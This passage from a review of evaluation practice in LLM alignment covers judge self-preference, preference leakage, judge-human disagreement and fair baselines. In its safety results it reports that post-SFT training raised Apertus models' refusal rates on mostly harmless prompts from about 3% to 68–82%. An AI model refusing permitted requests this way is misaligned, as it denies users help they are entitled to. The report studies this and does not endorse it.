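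The choice of measure can reverse whether a judge appears to favour its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, the GPT judge Terra ranked its own answer above 93.7% of competitors. Yet it scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, on a five-point scale, apparently because it marks strictly. When the researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer, all the judges favoured their own answers, and the two GPT judges did so most.

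*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family. Judges from four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, for 9,312 judgements in total. To measure the bias, the study kept the answers fixed and varied the judge. Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made the Qwen judge look biased by 16 points and the Yi judge not at all, mainly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. With the answers fixed, Yi's won 49.7% of the time with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. All four families showed the effect, which ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7. Adjusting for human verdicts on the same pairs didn't reduce it.

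Familiarity may be part of the cause. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of their own family's answers as to tokens of other families' answers. Adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%, although good writing could be easier to predict and also more appealing.

For comparison, the median gap between adjacent entries in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2 was 1.09 points when Awuni and colleagues checked in May 2026. But two alignment methods compared in the same paper usually start from the same base model, so any bias the judge has towards that model's family helps both about equally. Most of that bias should cancel out, though a bias towards one method's training data would not.

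### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured that bias in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They fine-tuned three copies of Mistral-7B, one on each teacher's answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. Finally, the three teachers acted as judges and compared the students' answers directly.

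On AlpacaEval 2, the winner depended on the judge. GPT-4o preferred the Mistral student that it had taught itself in 55.1% of comparisons with Gemini's student. With Gemini as judge, Gemini's student won 63.2%. Li and colleagues summarise such results in a preference leakage score:

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii}-\bar{w}_i}{\bar{w}_i} + \frac{w_{jj}-\bar{w}_j}{\bar{w}_j}\right)$$

Here $w_{ii}$ is the win rate that judge $i$ gives its own student, and $\bar{w}_i$ is that student's average win rate over judges $i$ and $j$. GPT-4o's student won 55.1% with GPT-4o as judge and 36.8% with Gemini. The first figure is 19.9% above their average of 45.95%. Gemini's student won 16.9% more than its average when Gemini was the judge, and the score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. A score of zero means the two judges show no net bias towards their own students. These figures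 are averages over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

| The two teachers, also the judges | Mistral-7B students (%) | Qwen-2.5-14B students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

Li and colleagues describe leakage as widespread, but every large score involves Gemini. The score combines two judges and can't show which one is biased, so the table would look much the same if Gemini alone favoured its students. A small human study partly supports this reading. Compared with three annotators' verdicts on 100 questions, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama 3.3. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may also favour similar answers, in which case swapping one for the other would reveal little.

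When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. But a small classifier trained for the task could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the teachers' influence was detectable. Much of that influence is on style. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style but keep their content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the format had nearly the same effect.

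Leakage was higher the more closely the teacher and the judge were related. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% when each teacher was also the judge, 8.9% when the judge was another model from the same series (such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o), and 2.8% when the judge was a more distantly related model (such as GPT-3.5 Turbo).

The second is that SFT leaks far more than DPO. Li and colleagues trained a model on human-written answers, then applied DPO with preference labels from GPT-4o or Gemini. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for SFT on the same models' answers. DPO's score may be lower partly because it changed the models less overall. But the difference makes sense, since a full answer gives a student far more of the teacher's style to copy than a preference label does. When one strong model is teacher, critic and evaluator, the simple baseline may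 therefore gain more from the overlap than the elaborate method. This adds to the doubt about Sharma and colleagues' evidence for SFT on GPT-4's answers.

However, leakage is too small to explain the change in the re-judged SimPO models' results. GPT-4 labelled their preference data, and the original judge was a version of GPT-4, so switching to GPT-4.1 could have removed an advantage for the preference methods. But when win rates are near 50%, a leakage score of 5.2% corresponds to a shift of about five points between two judges. On Arena-Hard, DPO went from 12.6 points ahead of SFT to 10.1 points behind, a swing of almost 23 points.

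### Two judges and a panel of people

When two judges disagree about a method, human ratings can help show which is closer to people's views. In *PolyAlign*, Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) collected both judges' verdicts and human ratings. They wanted models to answer as people would in each kind of conversation, instead of using one assistant style everywhere. Their first method, Bucket-SFT, groups the training examples by language, type and length, and gives each group equal weight. Their second, HDPO, adds to DPO a penalty based on a model's estimate of how far an answer departs from the human answers in its group.

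Sai Teja and colleagues trained four small models, of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, with each method. They had Qwen3-30B and Llama 3.3 70B grade the answers on eight qualities, then combined the grades into a score out of 100. Four people rated answers to 100 English prompts, 25 for each model, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table averages the English results over the four models.

| Method | Qwen judge (0–100) | Llama judge (0–100) | Human raters (1–5) |
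|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.4 | 57.6 | 3.75 |
| Ordinary SFT | 77.1 | 72.6 | 4.50 |
| Bucket-SFT | 76.7 | 71.7 | 4.72 |
| DPO | 71.6 | 67.2 | 3.30 |
| HDPO | 64.0 | 67.9 | 4.81 |

HDPO came first with the human raters, third with the Llama judge and fourth with the Qwen judge. Most of the disagreement between the judges comes from a single model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose HDPO version scored 51.2 with the Qwen judge and 70.5 with the Llama judge. The Qwen judge gave the lower score to a Qwen model, so favouritism towards its own family can't explain that score.

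The human ratings contradict that score. HDPO's average of 4.81 covers equal numbers of answers from four models, so even if the other three all scored a perfect 5, the Qwen2.5-1.5B answers must have averaged at least 4.24. That is equivalent to 81 on the judges' scale, about 30 points above the Qwen judge's score. The human raters and the judges used somewhat different criteria and saw different samples of prompts, but a gap this large is hard to explain that way.

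Sai Teja and colleagues suggest that the judges favour answers that resemble a single reference answer or a familiar assistant style. This is plausible, but the human raters may have been biased towards HDPO, because one of their criteria was agreement with a human-written reference answer and HDPO was trained with human answers as the winners in its preference pairs. The raters preferred HDPO to Bucket-SFT by only 0.09 points.

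The DPO results are more troubling for the use of LLM judges. Both judges rated the DPO models about ten points or more above the base models, while people rated them below the base models. A researcher who checked the first judge against the second would have found that they agreed and drawn the wrong conclusion about what people preferred.

### Why judges can agree with each other but not with people

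In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in human ratings of 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life, in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLM judges, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each answer on three criteria. Only task quality had requirements a rater could check. The table shows the average correlation between two individual raters.

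| Criterion | Judge and judge | Human and human | Judge and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but judges and people agreed much less. This could happen if every rating combined a part that all raters share, a part that only judges or only humans share, and individual noise. If the common part has the same weight in every rating, it accounts for 0.21 of the correlation on linguistic acceptability, which is the correlation between a judge and a human. The remaining 0.15 of the correlation within each group would then come from preferences that the other group doesn't share.

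Averaging several judges reduces their individual noise but not the preferences they share. On linguistic acceptability, a single judge had a correlation of about 0.25 with the average of two human raters, and an average of five judges had about 0.38. Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate to about 0.40 for an unlimited number of similar judges, while a third human reached about 0.43. For hallucinations, the extrapolated figure is 0.43 and the third human's is 0.44. These gaps are small and the extrapolation rests on only five judges, so the claim that no panel could match a person on these criteria is fragile. However, the comparison favors the judges, because it sets a panel's average against one person's noisy rating. On task quality, two judges were enough to do better than a third human.

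Mukherjee and colleagues also had judges choose the better of two answers to health questions, which is closer to how a win rate works. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.445 between judges but only 0.128 between judges and people. The data did not separate the labels of individual annotators, so there is no figure for how well people agreed with each other.

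LLM judges may do better in English, and the gap varied even among these languages, from large in Bengali to almost zero in Telugu. The study also didn't compare alignment methods, but it weakens the common practice of defending a surprising result by showing that several judges confirm it. If the judges favour the same features, their verdicts aren't independent, and a method whose outputs happen to have those features will win with all of them.

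Judges share some tastes, but *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found clear differences between them. For example, three judges preferred longer answers, while another, Skywork, did not. The paper warns that a single figure for agreement with humans can hide such differences. Two judges could each agree with people 65% of the time but make their mistakes on different prompts and in favour of different methods.

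### Results from retired judges

Most published comparisons of preference methods depend on judges that companies can withdraw, even in the middle of a study. Li and colleagues had to switch to Gemini 2.0 for their rewriting experiment because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available. Companies can also update a model without announcing it, so Mukherjee and colleagues published the dates of their calls and the raw verdicts.

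An old table still records what one judge preferred at the time, and comparisons within it remain meaningful, subject to the biases and noise that were there from the start. But once that judge is no longer available, researchers can't check the table or add to it. To include a new method, they have to score it with another judge, and they may be tempted to save money by copying the older methods' scores from the original paper.

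The re-judged SimPO models show why comparing new scores with published ones is unsafe. DPO scored 15.9% on Arena-Hard in the original study and 16.3% with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A researcher who re-ran only DPO to check whether the two setups matched would have concluded that they did. Comparing the new DPO score with the published SFT score of 3.3% would then have put DPO 13 points ahead, but DPO is ten points behind SFT when both are scored in the new setup.

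The problem also affects how to read Qu and colleagues' own results, because their main evaluation includes AlpacaEval 2, whose standard judge was the same retired model. They presumably ran AlpacaEval 2 before the shutdown or used a substitute judge. If they used a substitute, their 19.2% for DPO may be close to the 18.2% that Meng and colleagues reported for reasons other than agreement between the two judges.

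## When do elaborate methods win on measures other than a judge?

Elaborate methods have won clearly on tests that a program can mark, in one case where the judge's win rate hardly changed. The program can check the answer to a maths problem, run code against test cases, or count the words in a reply that had to stay under 100. These tests still work after a company retires a judge.

### A near-tie that hid a gain

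The best evidence comes from developers who publish scores after every stage of training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) does this for a family of open Swiss models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) for open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Both recipes start with SFT and add DPO and reinforcement learning (RL), in different orders. Their RL relies mainly on automatic checks. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to each prompt, and a checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Olmo 3's version then compares each reward with the group's average:

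$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, $A_i$ is +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

In the table, IFEval tests whether answers follow explicit format instructions, MATH contains competition problems, and the code column shows MBPP for Apertus and the stricter MBPP+ for Olmo.

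| Model | Stage | AlpacaEval (%) | IFEval (%) | MATH (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | SFT | 20.0 | 80.2 | 35.2 | 48.6 |
| | + RL | 20.6 | 85.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 |
| | + DPO | 32.7 | 89.6 | 44.6 | 51.2 |
| | + charter training | 42.7 | 90.0 | 41.4 | 52.6 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | SFT | 22.6 | 83.5 | 38.0 | 54.2 |
| | + RL | 25.9 | 90.8 | 45.8 | 56.4 |
| | + DPO | 59.4 | 89.8 | 52.8 | 62.2 |
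| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | SFT | 21.8 | 81.7 | 65.1 | 56.5 |
| | + DPO | 43.3 | 82.0 | 79.6 | 55.9 |
| | + RL | 40.9 | 85.6 | 87.3 | 60.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | SFT | 42.2 | 87.7 | 74.4 | 61.5 |
| | + DPO | 69.7 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 63.6 |
| | + RL | 59.8 | 88.8 | 93.4 | 65.1 |

RL raised Apertus's AlpacaEval score by 0.6 points at 8B and 3.3 at 70B. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so neither gain can be distinguished from zero if we treat the scores as independent. But RL also raised MATH scores by 4.5 and 7.8 points, IFEval scores by 5.6 and 7.3, and the average over six benchmarks that the developers never used to choose between checkpoints by 2.0 and 2.5. A researcher with only the AlpacaEval scores would have concluded that RL added little or nothing to SFT.

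Length may help explain the near-tie. At 70B, RL cut the average chat answer from 367 tokens to 253, which could have led the judge to prefer its answers less often. DPO then raised the average to 495 tokens, and the AlpacaEval score more than doubled.

The two kinds of score can also move in opposite directions. RL raised Olmo 3.1 32B's score on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems, from 23.3% to 57.9%, while its AlpacaEval score fell by ten points. The last stage for Apertus 8B, which trains the model to follow a charter of values, raised its AlpacaEval score by ten points but lowered its MATH score by 3.2 and its average over the six held-out benchmarks by 0.9.

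DPO raised the MATH scores of all four models by between 4.9 and 14.5 points. Preference optimisation can therefore improve skills with checkable answers, but it does not do so with every dataset, given the drop in world knowledge on SOS-Bench.

Safety results are mixed. RL and DPO together raised Apertus 8B's ToxiGen score from 53.8% to 81.9%, where a higher score means less toxic text. But over all the training after SFT, the same model's refusal rate on harmful-looking but mostly harmless prompts rose from 3.6% to 81.5%, and the 70B model's rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of these prompts deserve a refusal, so the final rates overstate the problem, but the increases are large. Olmo 3.1 32B had its best safety average, 92.1%, right after SFT and finished training at 89.5%.

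All these figures compare whole training recipes, so they don't isolate the effect of the objective. Each stage after SFT adds new prompts and more computation, and RL also adds a checker that is often given the correct answer. Part of the improvement on IFEval comes from Olmo 3's RL prompts, which include the kind of constraints IFEval tests. But RL also helped with constraints the models had not trained on, adding 3.0 points at 7B and 3.4 at 32B on IFBench.

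### The same answers as examples and as winners

One experiment in *Olmo 3* comes closer to isolating the effect of the training objective. The developers took a 7B reasoning model that had finished SFT and collected new answers from Qwen3 32B and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. They then either continued SFT on the 32B model's answers or ran DPO with those answers as winners and the 0.6B model's as losers. They evaluated the resulting models on ten tests, none of which used an LLM judge.

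| Training | Average of ten tests (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT, on the 32B model's answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO, 32B answers over 0.6B answers | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Training the model to copy the answers made it worse on all ten tests. Training it to prefer those answers to bad ones raised its average score, although it lowered its IFEval score. This is stronger evidence for the preference objective than Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison of SFT and DPO on UltraFeedback, because it doesn't rely on GPT-4 as both critic and evaluator.

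It also limits how far Sharma and colleagues' result for SFT on a better teacher's answers generalises. Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2% on these tests, 13 points above the student, but the student still lost six points by imitating it. The developers suspect the student had already seen better reasoning examples among the roughly two million in its SFT data. A lower learning rate might have reduced the loss, but seems unlikely to have produced a gain.

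In a separate comparison, with one run per recipe, the SFT model averaged 70.1%. Adding RL gave 71.9%, adding DPO gave 72.7%, and adding DPO and then RL gave 74.1%.

### Data, reward model or algorithm?

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tried to find which ingredient of preference optimisation matters most. It started from the SFT version of Tülu 2, a 13B model, and changed one ingredient at a time. It averaged scores over 11 benchmarks, including two versions of AlpacaEval.

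The preference data mattered most. DPO on 14 datasets gave average scores from 51.5% to 61.0%, compared with 56.8% for the SFT model, and three of the datasets made the model worse. Replacing DPO with PPO on the same data added 0.7 points on average over five datasets. Enlarging PPO's reward model from 13B to 70B added another 0.6 points. Adding more maths and coding prompts to PPO's training didn't help overall.

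The next table shows results with the best dataset, a version of UltraFeedback, and leaves out the category that includes AlpacaEval.

| Training | Factuality (%) | Reasoning (%) | Coding (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 91.8 |
| DPO | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 91.9 |
| PPO, 13B reward model | 56.0 | 52.0 | 47.7 | 91.8 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 55.4 | 53.9 | 47.3 | 91.9 |

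PPO's gains over DPO are in reasoning and, to a lesser extent, coding. PPO models wrote out their reasoning step by step more often than DPO models, so some of the improvement may come from this habit. Across the five datasets, PPO led DPO by 2.9 points on coding and 2.3 on safety. But the whole safety lead comes from one dataset of Chatbot Arena votes, where DPO's safety score dropped to 67.3% and PPO's to 79.4%. DPO was slightly ahead on the other four.

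PPO did best when the training prompts matched the test. With a 70B reward model and prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% to 62%. On tests that need long answers, the larger reward model also raised best-of-16's gain over SFT from 5.8 points to 10.3. It seems to have helped best-of-16, the simple method, more than PPO, the elaborate one, although PPO's 0.6-point improvement was measured on different tests.

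Ivison and colleagues also found that AlpacaEval scores kept improving with further PPO training while GSM8K and IFEval scores fell. Using AlpacaEval to decide when to stop training would therefore have produced a model that scored lower on the other two benchmarks than an earlier checkpoint.

### Why checking can teach what copying can't

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, asked why training on a model's own answers should help. A reward model learns from the same preference pairs as DPO, the answers a model writes during training contain no new human judgements, and processing data can't add information to it. They proved that RL with a reward model and DPO would produce the same model if reward models and language models could express exactly the same preferences and training always found the best solution.

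Sampling alone doesn't help either. Suppose a method treats an SFT example as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser. In the simplest version, the update is the ordinary SFT update plus a term for the model's own answers, and that term averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

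Here $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. The probabilities of all possible answers always add to 1, so no change to the parameters can raise their sum. The model's own answers are useful only when something separates the good ones from the bad.

Yet in practice, sampling with a reward model helps. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia research models to summarise Reddit posts. Offline DPO used human preference pairs. For online DPO, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same human pairs ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. Both methods used the same loss and settings. With GPT-4o as judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, regardless of how much of the preference data they used.

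They argue that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. You can check a route through a maze by confirming that it crosses no walls and ends at the exit, but to produce one you need to know which way to turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones, so a reward model can learn more from the same preference pairs. RL then has to search only among models that do well under that simple rule, whereas DPO has to learn directly how to produce good answers.

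DPO's implicit reward has the same problem because it is a sum over tokens, and the right probability for each token depends on every way the answer could continue. A separate reward model scores only the finished answer. With unlimited preference data the two methods should perform equally well, so the claimed advantage of a separate reward model is that it learns better from limited data.

Several results support this account. Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did. Reward models much smaller than the language model chose best-of-n answers about as well as full-sized ones, which suggests that recognising a good summary takes less capacity than writing one. The advantage doesn't seem to come from extra training or extra samples alone, since a second pass of offline DPO didn't close the gap and nearly tripling the prompts for online DPO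 barely helped.

The theory also predicts that the advantage should disappear when checking an answer is no easier than producing one. Online DPO gained about one point at most when summaries were only two words long, and nothing when the reward counted overlap with a human-written summary. Both results fit the prediction, but both have other explanations. With the overlap reward, the reward model isn't given the human-written summary, so it may have been too inaccurate to help. Two-word summaries can barely differ in length or style, so if GPT-4o had been rewarding either in the longer summaries, that part of the advantage would have disappeared too.

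Swamy and colleagues ran one comparison without GPT-4o. They measured how well each model fitted the human preferences, with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model, and a round of online DPO also improved this score. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come only from the judge. But the result doesn't show that people would prefer the new summaries, because the score is the training objective.

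Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *ReSyn* (2026), a reasoning model learned faster from RL when programs checked its solutions than when it had to match answers written by another model. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that training on comparisons helps larger models more, but it again measures this by win rate against the base model, which rises from 54.6% at 0.6B to 75.2% at 14B. On factual questions, checking may help little, since a model that doesn't know a fact often can't check it either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work that, on one set of factual questions, found no gap between models' ability to check answers and their ability to produce them. Its own experiments with invented facts found a gap, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training.

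### When RL has little to add

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give the clearest counterexample. They wrote 1,877 synthetic problems about diagnosing failures in AI training runs, and a program to grade the answers. In a pilot, SFT on 1,200 correct examples raised the score on the hard problems from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of RL on the base model left it at 0.314. In the main experiment, 60 steps of RL after SFT added 0.22 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.51. On problems unlike the training set, RL added 0.33 points, which was barely statistically significant.

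This may be because most of the remaining errors were systematic, with the SFT model making the same mistake in every sample. When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, $A_i$ is zero for each of them, so they provide no training signal for RL.

Sixty steps is also a short run. The Olmo 3 team trained its 32B reasoning model for 750 steps, then continued to 2,300. The model's IFBench score rose from 47.6% to 68.1%, and it was still improving when they stopped.

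Better SFT examples can sometimes replace DPO and RL. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) fine-tuned the Olmo 3 7B base model on answers adapted to what the model already knew. The resulting model had a higher share of supported claims than Olmo's official SFT, DPO and RL versions on a test that checks the factual claims in long answers. On format instructions and maths, however, *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that RL with a 20B model as the checker beat SFT on answers from a 120B model, and that SFT made the trained model worse at maths.

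So far, RL has done best where answers are easy to check, the model gets some of them right, and training continues for hundreds of steps. DPO has done best with pairs that differ clearly in the skill being tested. Checking answers with a reward model is riskier than checking them with a program, as the loss of accuracy in Oh and colleagues' online DPO experiments showed.

Most of the controlled evidence comes from small models. The Apertus and Olmo results extend to 70B and 32B models, but each training stage also adds data. The Olmo comparison of SFT and DPO on the same winning answers used a 7B model, and Ivison and colleagues worked mainly with 13B models. *TriPhysBench* (2026) reports that DPO after SFT raised answer correctness on physical reasoning by 3.3 points at 4B, 1.2 at 9B and 8.7 at 27B. The test had only 110 questions, so even the largest gain amounts to fewer than ten questions,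 which is too few to establish that DPO helps larger models more.

### What human assessors preferred

Human ratings can cover qualities that no program can check. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, September 2026) reports a blind comparison of three versions of Gemma 3 4B. They wanted the model to answer ethical, social and religious questions in line with a framework based on Islamic scholarship. Seven experts spent about a year writing and approving 2,782 example answers and assembling 5,386 preference pairs.

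All three versions went through general SFT and then general DPO. The baseline used only the general data. The second version, called SFT-Only, added the experts' examples to the SFT stage, and the third, SFT+DPO, also added the experts' preference pairs to the DPO stage. The three senior experts who led the curation teams each wrote 50 new prompts, and all three judged every pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which answer.

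SFT-Only won 51.3% of judgements against the baseline and lost 14.4%. The rest were ties or cases where both answers failed. The result depended heavily on who wrote the prompts.

| Prompts written by | SFT-Only wins, expert 1 judging (%) | Expert 2 judging (%) | Expert 3 judging (%) | All three (%) | Baseline wins, all three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 64 | 94 | 82 | 80.0 | 6.7 |
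| Expert 2 | 18 | 44 | 38 | 33.3 | 20.7 |
| Expert 3 | 24 | 36 | 62 | 40.7 | 16.0 |

Sencar and colleagues looked for bias by comparing each expert's verdicts on their own prompts with their verdicts on the others' prompts, and found large differences in different directions. This comparison can't separate bias from the effect of the prompts, since expert 1's prompts favoured the new model whoever judged them. Reading across the rows avoids this problem by comparing verdicts on the same prompts. Experts 2 and 3 were each the most favourable judge of their own prompts, while expert 1, who was strict throughout, was the least favourable. Some favouritism is therefore possible, but it can't explain the whole result, because each expert also preferred SFT-Only to the baseline on prompts the other two had written.

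Length is harder to rule out. SFT-Only's answers averaged 340 words and the baseline's 152, and longer answers won more often. The experts wanted more context and explanation, so the extra length may be part of why the answers were better.

The experts' preference pairs added much less. SFT+DPO beat SFT-Only in 28.0% of judgements and lost in 20.9%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.17). The two models' answers were about equally long, so length can't explain the lead. The models did equally well on expert 1's prompts, while SFT+DPO won twice as often as it lost on expert 3's. The experts agreed on individual prompts barely more often than they would by chance (kappa = 0.036).

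So near-ties also occur with human judges. But this near-tie doesn't show that DPO adds nothing to SFT, because the SFT-Only model had already been trained with DPO on about 190,000 general pairs. The experts' pairs made up less than 3% of the preference data. Their SFT examples made a large difference despite being only about 0.1% of the SFT data.

Other human ratings are inconclusive, since raters favoured PPO trained on human preferences in AlpacaFarm but rated DPO poorly in PolyAlign. These studies used models of at most seven billion parameters, so they don't show whether people would notice the gains that larger models make on maths and code.

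## How should alignment methods be compared?

Many of the doubtful results so far have ordinary causes, such as an untuned baseline or a judge that had also labelled the training data. Researchers testing a new method can avoid most of these problems by deciding before training starts which baselines to run, what resources each one gets, which judge to use, and what would count as a win or a tie.

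### Baselines for a new method

Each baseline below tests a cheaper explanation for a high win rate.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model with a good prompt | Did the model need training at all? | Writing the prompt |
| SFT on the strongest available teacher | Do the preference labels only make up for weak example answers? | One teacher answer per training prompt |
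| More SFT on the preferred answers | Do the losing answers add anything? | One SFT run |
| Random subset of equal size | Does a selection rule beat chance? | Several short training runs |
| Longest examples, in equal number | Does the rule mostly find long answers? | One short training run |
| Best-of-n from the SFT model | Does training beat sampling and ranking? | A reward model and n answers per test prompt |
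| Tuned DPO | Does a new loss improve on the standard one? | A search over settings |

A paper needs only the baselines that bear on its claim. The two subsets, for example, matter for methods that select data.

The prompt for the starting model should ask for answers as detailed as the new method's. Dubois and colleagues showed that prompting for detail instead of brevity can raise a raw win rate by more than most training methods do. For SFT, the example answers should come from the strongest model that the new method uses anywhere, even if the method uses it only to label preferences. That model could have written the answers too, and Sharma and colleagues found that SFT on such answers alone could match the full pipeline. Best-of-n should use the new method's own reward model, at several values of $n$, because a very large $n$ can select answers that the reward model overrates.

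### Equal data, compute and tuning

Equal data can mean the same number of examples or the same spending on them. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) paid $0.0023 for each example answer and $0.0011 for each preference label when GPT-4o produced data for school maths problems. At those prices, $23 buys 10,000 example answers for SFT or about 21,000 preference labels for preference optimisation, so a comparison with equal numbers of examples gives SFT about twice the budget.

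The best method can also depend on the data budget. Across four tasks and more than 1,000 training runs, Raghavendra and colleagues found that SFT alone did best with fewer than 1,000 examples. With more data, SFT followed by DPO did better, often with most of the budget used for preference data. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. A result at one budget may not hold at another, so it is worth comparing methods at two.

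Compute is harder to equalise. A DPO update processes two answers instead of one and also runs both through the frozen reference model. A backward pass takes roughly twice the compute of a forward pass, so one DPO pass over the pairs takes about 2.7 times the compute of one SFT pass over the winning answers. Continued SFT should therefore get extra passes, or the number of passes should be tuned. The comparison should also count the sampling, labelling and selection that a method needs. Oh and colleagues gave random and active selection the same number of labels and updates, but active selection took 20 times as long per cycle, so a model using random selection could have trained on far more pairs in the same time.

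Hyperparameter tuning can change which method wins a comparison. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B using DPO with 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. According to their LLM judge, the best DPO model would beat the SFT model 73% of the time and would beat the worst DPO model 84.5% of the time. With the worst settings, DPO did worse than SFT. A researcher who happened to pick those settings could report that SFT, or almost any new loss, beats DPO.

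Copying settings from another paper doesn't solve this. For both the 8B and 14B models, the best of nine settings on one preference dataset was the worst on UltraFeedback. Choosing settings by validation loss, the DPO loss on held-out pairs, also worked poorly, giving a setting about halfway between the best and the worst on average. Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting only once, so some of these differences are noise, but a reversal from best to worst at two model sizes probably isn't just noise.

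A fair comparison tunes each method's hyperparameters with a similar search. *Pre-DPO* (2025) tried seven values of $\beta$ for DPO and 12 combinations of settings for SimPO, then tested four learning rates on the best two settings for each method. This took 15 runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO. *InCo-DPO* (2025) tuned its methods less evenly, searching over learning rates for the new method but using, for the ordinary baseline, values that Meng and colleagues had recommended.

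Short runs reduce the compute needed to search for good settings. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on model size. Training nine settings to that point and finishing only the best two takes about as much compute as four full runs, instead of nine.

Researchers should choose every method's settings by the same measure, on prompts that are not in the final test. For Qwen3-4B, the learning rate that gave the best chat scores was one-fifth of the rate that gave the best scores on tests with known answers. If one method is tuned on chat scores and another on maths scores, the comparison favours the method tuned on the measure used in the final table.

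### Rules for judging

The evaluator should come from a different model family than the teacher and the critic, because students pick up habits that their teachers favour. A second judge from another family guards against the peculiarities of the first. In the DPO tuning study, Qwen and Gemma judges' rankings of the nine settings had correlations of at least 0.90 for models with 1.7 billion parameters or more. For the 0.6B model the correlation was −0.27, so a researcher who tunes on a tiny model to save money may be choosing settings that only one judge favours. Judges can also share preferences that people don't have, so agreement between them is only a partial check.

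LLM judges should also be compared with a simple baseline. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes with human votes. With a default prompt, the judges below 7B parameters did no better than a rule that always picks the longer answer. This rule takes almost no compute to run, and if it ranks methods in the same order as the judge, length may explain the whole result.

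Open-weight judges, which anyone can download, remain available after a company retires its own models. But repeating a test also requires the same answers. When SFT rose from last place to first under GPT-4.1, the result was hard to interpret partly because the answers might have changed along with the judge. Researchers can avoid that doubt by publishing every answer, the exact judging prompt and every verdict, all of which are cheap to store. Later judges can then score the same text.

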